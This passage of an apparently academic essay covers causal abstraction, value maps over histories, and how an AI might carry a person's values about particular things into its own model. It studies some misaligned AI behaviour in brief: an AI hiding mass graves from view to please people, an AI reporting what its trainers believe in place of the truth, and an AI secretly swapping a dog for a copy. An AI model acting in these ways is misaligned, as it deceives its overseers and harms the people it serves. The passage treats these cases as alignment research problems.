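Kekić and colleagues prove that a linear system with Gaussian noise has only one such summary with a single cause, apart from its scale, if the target doesn't influence its candidate causes and the interventions are varied enough. This uniqueness is useful because it prevents the modeller from choosing a summary to fit a preferred explanation.

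They also tried a non-linear system, in which a ball rolls in a valley with two dips separated by a hump. Friction is strong enough that the ball either stays in the left dip or crosses the hump once and stays in the right one. The simulation changed the ball's velocity slightly at random at every time step. The method gave most weight to the period when the ball either crosses the hump or fails to. The ball's position near the end would have better predicted where it finished, but pushing the ball then would hardly have changed the outcome.

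In another simulation, springs connected four masses that moved freely in a plane. The target was the speed of their centre of mass along a diagonal. The method found two causes, horizontal and vertical motion, and weighted the pushes on each mass in proportion to how heavy it was. This agrees with the physics, since the same change in velocity gives a heavier mass more momentum.

This method is far from a lookup table because its weights are linear and its target is fixed. But those constraints would also prevent it from following a token on the ring, and it produces one number per cause for a whole run instead of a coarse trajectory.

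### Surrogates for an epidemic

Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models*, produce coarse trajectories. Their fine model simulates an epidemic on a square grid, where each person is susceptible, infected or recovered and can catch the disease only from direct neighbours. A lockdown sets the chance of infection to zero for about five time steps. The coarse model, or surrogate, tracks only how many people are in each condition at each time.

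The value map is fixed in advance and counts people at every time step, so it is simple, adapted and the same throughout. The intervention map leaves the time of the lockdown unchanged, and a small neural network learns to convert the grid's infection and recovery rates into the surrogate's. Training adjusts this network and the surrogate together.

Dyer and colleagues compared three kinds of surrogate: standard epidemic equations, a recurrent neural network (which has a memory of earlier steps), and a combination of the two. They trained each kind once on runs that included lockdowns and once on runs without any. These are the median squared errors over five repeats:

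| Surrogate | Lockdowns possible in test: trained with lockdowns | Lockdowns possible in test: trained without | No lockdowns in test: trained with lockdowns | No lockdowns in test: trained without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.35 | 4.94 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Equations and network | 0.34 | 1.85 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Equations alone | 0.82 | 2.24 | 1.84 | 0.44 |

Surrogates trained without lockdowns predicted ordinary epidemics well but lockdowns badly. In the original simulation, any lockdown led to fewer infections than none. But one of the five recurrent networks trained without lockdowns ranked having no lockdown as the best policy, and none of the five ranked it as the worst. No surrogate trained with lockdowns ranked it as the best, and all of them ranked it as the worst except the equations alone, which failed to do so in two of five repeats.

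Training with lockdowns made the surrogates less accurate on ordinary epidemics. The paper describes this loss as minor, which is fair for the two surrogates that contain a network. For the equations alone, the error more than quadrupled, apparently because they had too little freedom to fit both situations at once.

Like Kekić and colleagues, Dyer and colleagues minimise the average error over interventions. They prove that if this average is low enough, a randomly chosen intervention is unlikely to have a large error. The error for a particular policy could still be large. The surrogates ran about three times as fast as the original.

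### Can the scores tell good maps from bad ones?

A low error is reassuring only if a bad coarse model would have had a high one. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested this for more than thirty scores. They simulated ten systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a gene network and an old computer processor, each with a known coarse explanation. They then deliberately broke each explanation and checked whether the scores changed.

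Some scores compare whole trajectories, for example by their average squared difference, their frequencies, or their distance after stretching one to line up with the other. These scores apply only to systems that change over time. Like all scores that rely on observation alone, they can be perfect for a model that gets the causes wrong. Suppose $x$ determines both $m=2x+1$ and $y=3x+2$. A coarse model in which $m$ causes $y$ through $y=1.5m+0.5$ gives exactly the same values, but wrongly predicts that changing $m$ will change $y$.

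Scores based on interventions did much better, though some did better than others. Méloux and colleagues designed six subtle flaws and compared interchange accuracy, the score Sutter and colleagues used, with a new one called the Causal Abstraction Error. To compute the new score, they sample interventions on one or several variables at once and average the mismatch between the two models. They also disturb variables that the coarse model leaves out, to check that those variables don't matter.

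| Flaw in the coarse model | Interchange accuracy detects it? | New score without disturbing omitted variables? | Full new score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a resource that changes the number of prey | No | No | Yes |
| Omits a backup path that opens when one of two variables changes | No | No | Yes |
| Gets an intermediate value wrong but corrects for it later | No | Yes | Yes |
| Treats a side effect as a cause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
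| Is wrong only about states that never arise naturally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misses that one effect causes another | No | Yes | Yes |

About 30 random interventions were enough to detect most of the broken explanations. The number needed depends mainly on how rare the errors are. If a coarse model is wrong in one case in a thousand, we need about 3,000 random interventions for a 95% chance of detecting the error at least once. A map that fails only when two tokens meet could easily pass a short test.

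There is less evidence than the table suggests for the part of the test that disturbs omitted variables. In most of the ten systems, the coarse model omits nothing, so this part has nothing to disturb. Apart from the specially designed flaws, only the gene network and a logic circuit have omitted variables. All the coarse models are also deterministic.

More importantly for maps on trajectories, Méloux and colleagues wrote the value maps by hand and tested only whether the scores could detect a bad explanation when the map was sensible. They acknowledge that a contrived enough map could still pass. On the ring, the switching map and the prime map would presumably both pass the new score, since each agrees with its coarse model under every allowed intervention.

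### Objects that come and go

None of these tests requires a map to follow an object while the list of variables changes. The valley always contains one ball. The epidemic has the same people on the same grid throughout, and the surrogate only counts them. The numbers of predators and prey change, but the coarse model contains only the two totals, so swapping one rabbit for another wouldn't affect any score.

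The closest test in this respect is still García-Fernández and colleagues' radar simulation, which counted switched tracks as well as missed and false targets. But it included no interventions on the targets, so it tested tracking rather than causal abstraction.

A direct test could use a simulator, like the ring with a splitter, that labels every object but leaves the labels out of the fine record. Researchers would move, remove or split objects partway through a run, then check where the map places each object against the hidden labels. The switching map would be a good known failure to include, because it satisfies consistency perfectly but would disagree with the hidden labels at tick 11.

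## What would such a map do for values about particular things?

Suppose someone asks an AI system to look after their dog. The owner's model of the world includes this dog, but the AI's model might be much more detailed, with variables for tissue, motion and light and none for "this dog". To carry out the request, the AI has to work out what in its own model the owner cares about.

Wentworth describes the general difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People's values concern things in their own models of the world, such as trees, cars and other people, which they infer from what they see and hear. But people want these things to *actually* go well, whatever they believe. Someone may hope that a friend who vanished ten years ago is living happily, even though they will never find out. An AI that aims only at people's beliefs can go badly wrong. Wentworth imagines one that asks people to rank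 possible worlds based on pictures. They rank a world low if they notice mass graves in the pictures, so the AI concludes that they want mass killings kept out of the news.

The AI can't simply adopt the person's model, because that model may predict badly. But the things the person values may not be defined in the AI's own model, and some, such as the happiness of ghosts, may have no counterpart there at all. Wentworth therefore asks which functions of which variables in the AI's model, if any, correspond to the things in the person's model. A value map is one possible answer. Wentworth expects that even an alien could recognise trees, because examining one tree gives information about others. This may help the AI identify trees in general, but if a person loves one particular tree, the AI must also tell it apart from the rest.

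### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed an early method for carrying values from one model to another. When an agent adopts a better model, a goal defined in the old one may no longer make sense. For example, a goal about the movement of atoms is hard to interpret in a quantum model that doesn't include atoms. The agent could instead pursue certain sensor readings, which both models share, but de Blanc rejects this because the readings are just a proxy for what people want to happen in the world.

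Both models are finite state machines. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new hidden state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. The old model has a table $T_0^x$ of transition probabilities for each action $x$ and a table $A_0$ of sensor probabilities. The new model has tables $T_1^x$ and $A_1$. The method looks for a map $\phi$ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a map $\psi$ in the other direction, such that

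$$T_1^x\approx\psi\,T_0^x\,\phi,\qquad T_0^x\approx\phi\,T_1^x\,\psi,\qquad A_1\approx A_0\,\phi,\qquad A_0\approx A_1\,\psi.$$

The first condition means the agent can predict the new model's next state by translating the present state into the old model, predicting there, and translating back. A computer searches for the two maps that minimize the total mismatch. (The paper's formula for the total has an extra map in each sensor term, which makes the table sizes incompatible, but its text describes the conditions above.) If $U$ is the old utility function, the new one is $U\circ\phi$, so each new state gets the average utility of the old states it might correspond to.

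De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten searches, $\phi$ matched each end with the same end of the old corridor and split the new middle square about equally between the two old middle squares. The right-hand end kept a utility of 1 and every other square got 0, so the agent kept its goal. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

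The method does less well on the ring of six sites. The owner's model has six states, one for each site where A could be, with B always opposite. The AI's model has only three states, one for each pattern of occupied sites. The actions are "rest" and "step". The sensor shows which sites are occupied but can't distinguish A from B, whereas it can distinguish the corridor's ends. The best $\phi$ maps {0, 3} to "A is at 0" and "A is at 3" with probability one half each. No other choice does better, because three states can't represent six separately.

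### Saving token A

Suppose the owner wants A to survive, and the AI has to clear one of the two occupied sites. With de Blanc's map, clearing either site has the same expected utility, so a trivial difference between the two actions could decide which token the AI destroys. A trajectory map can give the AI a better chance of sparing A, though this advantage shrinks each time the tokens meet. Suppose as before that when they meet, they pass through each other 10% of the time.

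| What the AI uses | What it concludes | Chance that A survives |
|---|---|---|
| State map, sites {0, 3} occupied | A is equally likely to be at either site | 50% |
| Trajectory map, after three rests | A is at 0, so clear 3 | 100% |
| Trajectory map, after three steps | A is at 3, so clear 0 | 100% |
| Trajectory map, after one meeting | A is probably on its original side | 90% |
| Trajectory map, after ten meetings | A is slightly more likely to be on its original side | 55% |
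| Trajectory map, after a meeting that leaves no fact about which token is A | Neither token is definitely A | Undefined |

In the last case, the owner doesn't prefer either token. If the map still named one of them "A", the AI would act on a preference the owner doesn't have.

### Final states and histories

In the owner's model, whether the wish is met depends only on whether A is there in the final state, but in the AI's model it depends on the history. Clearing site 0 always leaves a token at site 3, and the owner is pleased only if that token is A.

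Reinforcement learning usually scores a run by adding up rewards for its individual transitions. No such rewards can express the owner's wish in the AI's model:

| Run | Does A survive? |
|---|---|
| Rest three times, then clear site 0 | No |
| Rest three times, then clear site 3 | Yes |
| Step three times, then clear site 0 | Yes |
| Step three times, then clear site 3 | No |

Taken together, the two runs in which A survives contain the same transitions at the same times as the two runs in which it doesn't. The two pairs must therefore have the same total reward, although the owner wants only one of them.

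Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, avoid this restriction by giving a value directly to each whole trajectory $\xi$:

$$G(\xi)=\sum_{\omega}\lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R(\omega).$$

Here $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ is how strongly feature $\omega$ is present in trajectory $\xi$, and $R(\omega)$ is how much the person likes that feature. Lang and Forré call $\lambda$ the person's ontology. $\lambda$ is a value map on trajectories, and "A survives" can be one of its features.

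Their main question is whether an AI can infer $G$ from feedback when people misjudge what happened. In one example, a reviewer scores pieces of code but overlooks a security flaw. The scores are consistent with a goal that *rewards* security flaws. Adding a piece of code in which the reviewer notices the flaw removes the ambiguity.

The same thing can happen on the ring. Let $a$ be the value of A's survival and $b$ the value of B's. If the owner sees only which site is occupied at the end, either token seems equally likely to have survived, so the feedback is always $(a+b)/2$, and someone who loves A would give the same scores as someone who loves B. If the owner also watches one run from start to finish and sees A survive, the feedback for that run is $a$, and the AI can work out both values.

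This inference requires the AI to know the owner's features and what the owner believed in each case. Lang and Forré show that a richer set of features can replace the person's own if a linear map converts it into theirs and it matches their beliefs. They suggest taking such features from a large pretrained model. As we saw, no linear map from the record of occupied sites can follow A, so the pretrained model's features would already have to encode the relevant history.

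### Recent work on translation

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) bears on whether we can expect an AI's model to contain the concepts that people use. It considers two observers who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, each with hidden variables that explain all the correlation between the parts. The paper proves that the first observer's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second's, whatever variables the second uses, exactly when each part alone is enough to determine the first observer's variable. This condition is necessary because the second observer could use either part itself as the hidden variable. The temperature of a gas comes close to meeting the condition, because any sizeable region of the gas reveals it.

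We can apply this test to A by cutting a six-tick run at tick 3 and including the pattern at that tick in both halves. The pattern passes because it appears in both halves and explains all the correlation between them. A's site at tick 3 fails because the second half is compatible with two locations for A. The owner therefore has no guarantee that the AI's model contains A. An AI that remembers the first half could work out where A is, but one that remembers only the current pattern couldn't. If A had a permanent, visible scratch, either half would reveal its location and the guarantee would hold. Most dogs are more like the scratched token, though a perfect copy would have the same identifying marks.

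*Do You Know What I Mean?* (2025) shows that an ideal translation between two agents' languages exists exactly when both languages are incomplete descriptions of one joint set of states. For the ring, the joint set could be the labelled arrangements of tokens. But even if the AI knew that set, it would still need the history to know which arrangement is the actual one. *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge* (2025) argues that agents need a translation step even if they share a causal model over the same variables, because their internal representations may differ.

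A good translation also doesn't ensure that the AI will report what it knows. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) assume that the human and the AI already share the same variables. They consider training methods that judge an AI only by its behaviour and don't distinguish between AIs that perform equally well in training. Such a method may produce an AI that gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe, even if every evaluation during training was correct. For example, trainers could reward correct answers to "Where is A?" on runs that they watched throughout. An AI that reports A's location and one that reports where the trainers *think* A is would both get perfect scores, and their answers would differ only once the trainers missed a step. Friedl and colleagues leave open what an honest answer would be if the AI's model had no variable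 matching the question. A trajectory map could give the question a meaning, but it wouldn't give the AI a reason to answer honestly.

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, look for signs that a person's list of concepts is incomplete. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and expects that moving closer to the North Pole always means moving away from the South Pole. A diver can get closer to both by going deeper, but depth is missing from this person's list. Their measure flags a pair of opposing known concepts when an unnamed feature of a neural network is aligned with both or opposed to both. In 50 simulations each of a flat and a round world, the measure was higher in the round world, but only when it gave more weight to directions that mattered for the task. They also detected the effect in language and vision models. An AI might use such a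 measure to notice that the owner has no concept for something, but it would still have to find out what the owner wants done about it.

### Missing histories and missing preferences

An AI that begins observing the ring at tick 3 doesn't know the earlier steps, so even with a trajectory map it can only assign a probability of one half to each possible location of A. The owner's wish is still definite, like the wish about the vanished friend. Suppose A's survival is worth 10 to the owner. If the AI clears a site at random, it achieves 5 on average, and if it knew the history it could achieve 10. It should therefore be willing to spend up to 5 on finding a recording, asking a witness, or finding a way to avoid clearing either site.

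More information doesn't help if the owner's model doesn't cover what happened. Suppose a token divides into two equal halves, and the owner had never imagined this was possible. A map that labels one half "A" attributes to the owner a preference they never had. De Blanc's method can't avoid this, because $\phi$ has to spread a total probability of 1 over the old states and can't represent a new state that matches none of them.

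We can instead let the map return no value, so that the AI knows the wish doesn't cover the case and can ask the owner. If it can't ask, it can look for an action that is acceptable on every plausible reading, such as keeping both halves. Sometimes no such action exists, and the AI then needs some idea of how this owner would extend the wish. That depends on the owner, so a general rule for matching models can't supply it. De Blanc similarly suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

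### Would an exact replacement do?

Suppose the AI destroys a thing and builds an exact copy. If identity isn't what matters, the owner may have lost nothing. For people, Parfit argued in *Is personal identity what matters?* (2007) that psychological continuity and connectedness are what matter in survival. These can hold between a person and a replica made by a teleporter, even if the replica isn't the same person. As we saw, continuity can also link one person to two later people. Parfit, in *The indeterminacy of identity* (1993), calls the question of which one is then the original "empty".

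But Parfit's argument doesn't make B an acceptable substitute for A. B looks like A but didn't develop from it, whereas a replica made from a scan of A did. The AI would still need a map on trajectories, but the map would follow continuity and could pick out two things at once. If two tokens meet and there is no fact about which is which afterwards, both are equally continuous with A, so an owner who shares Parfit's view could be content with either. The argument needs a further step to apply to paintings, because a painting has no psychology to continue.

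G. A. Cohen thought that replacing a thing, like replacing a person, could be a loss. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something better could replace them. He thinks we can value something as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to us, and not only for the amount of value in it. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes Cohen's example of someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one, and so treats the first statue as a mere container for beauty.

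The bias has limits. Bader (2013), reviewing Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, expresses it as a rule that we should replace $x$ with $y$ only if $y$'s value exceeds $x$'s by more than a bonus $\Delta(x)$. Suppose a statue is worth 10, possible replacements are worth 12 and 14, and the bonus is always 3. We should replace the statue with the 14 but not with the 12. If somebody wrongly replaces it with the 12, we should then keep the 12, because the 14 is only 2 better. What an AI should do therefore depends on what already exists, even when the possible results are the same. Bader objects that the replacement gets its own bonus once it exists, so in hindsight we may have nothing to regret. He suggests that things like the statue have a status we should respect, instead of extra value.

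Nebel points out that a bias towards whatever exists can protect the wrong thing. Suppose we had a valuable forgery of the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, and could recover the original by destroying the forgery. Nebel thinks we would have reason to destroy it, but Cohen's bias favours keeping it. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, explains the wish to restore lost things by our attachment to what has been part of our lives. Breaking an attachment is painful, and Quigley argues that some disposition to accept what we have makes us more content. But if pain were the only reason to avoid replacement, an AI could secretly swap a dog for a perfect copy without harming the owner, and an owner who cares about the actual dog would presumably disagree that this was harmless.

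Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that many of Cohen's examples can be explained without a special bias, because a thing's history can be a source of its value. Even a perfect copy of the dog can be worth less to the owner, because it has a different history. An AI could represent this with an ordinary utility function over histories, provided its map recorded the swap.
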